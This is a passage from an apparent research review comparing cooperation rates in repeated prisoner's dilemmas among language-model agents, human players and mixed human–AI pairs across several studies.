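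Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, as it did for Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learning agents. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Giving the models more information about the past reduced cooperation further.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated competition between the models. All six began with equal shares of a population, and those that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose to 98%. No model changed its behaviour, so the increase came entirely from changes in which models met.

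Varying δ between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to cooperation in repeated play. But this is a weak test of whether the models respond to δ, because every value was above the game's risk threshold of 0.67. Anwar and Georgalos describe stronger evidence from an earlier version of Kasberger and colleagues' study, in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates that barely changed with δ or R, whereas people respond strongly to both.

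### Mixed and agent pairs in the same game

No 2026 experiment appears to have observed both mixed pairs and agent pairs in the same repeated dilemma. The closest comparison is of Anwar and Georgalos's mixed pairs with the agent pairs in *CoopEval*. Both studies used GPT-5.2 and a δ of 0.8, and their prisoner's dilemmas have almost the same risk threshold. Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of choices, while the agents in *CoopEval* cooperated with each other in 77%. This suggests that agent pairs cooperate more than mixed pairs when neither can chat, but the studies used different instructions, and the 77% is an average over six models.

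People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 84% of choices after a conversation, more often than the agents cooperated without a conversation. Tewolde and colleagues did not test cheap talk, reasoning that defecting remains the better move in a single round whatever the players say. In a repeated game, however, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria, and talk can help players choose between them. Two language models might therefore also cooperate more if they could talk first.

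In an older study, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models including GPT-4 play games of fixed length both with each other and with people. The models did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma type but poorly in games that required coordination. GPT-4 also tended not to forgive a single defection, unlike GPT-5.2 when it could chat before every round, so these results may not apply to newer models.

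Results from human pairs and agent pairs may not predict how mixed pairs behave. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs made up of two copies of GPT-5, and mixed pairs in a task where partners had to develop shared ways of referring to abstract figures. The human pairs and the GPT-5 pairs formed conventions, but the mixed pairs did not. Neither player could gain by exploiting the other in this task, so temptation to defect did not cause the failure.
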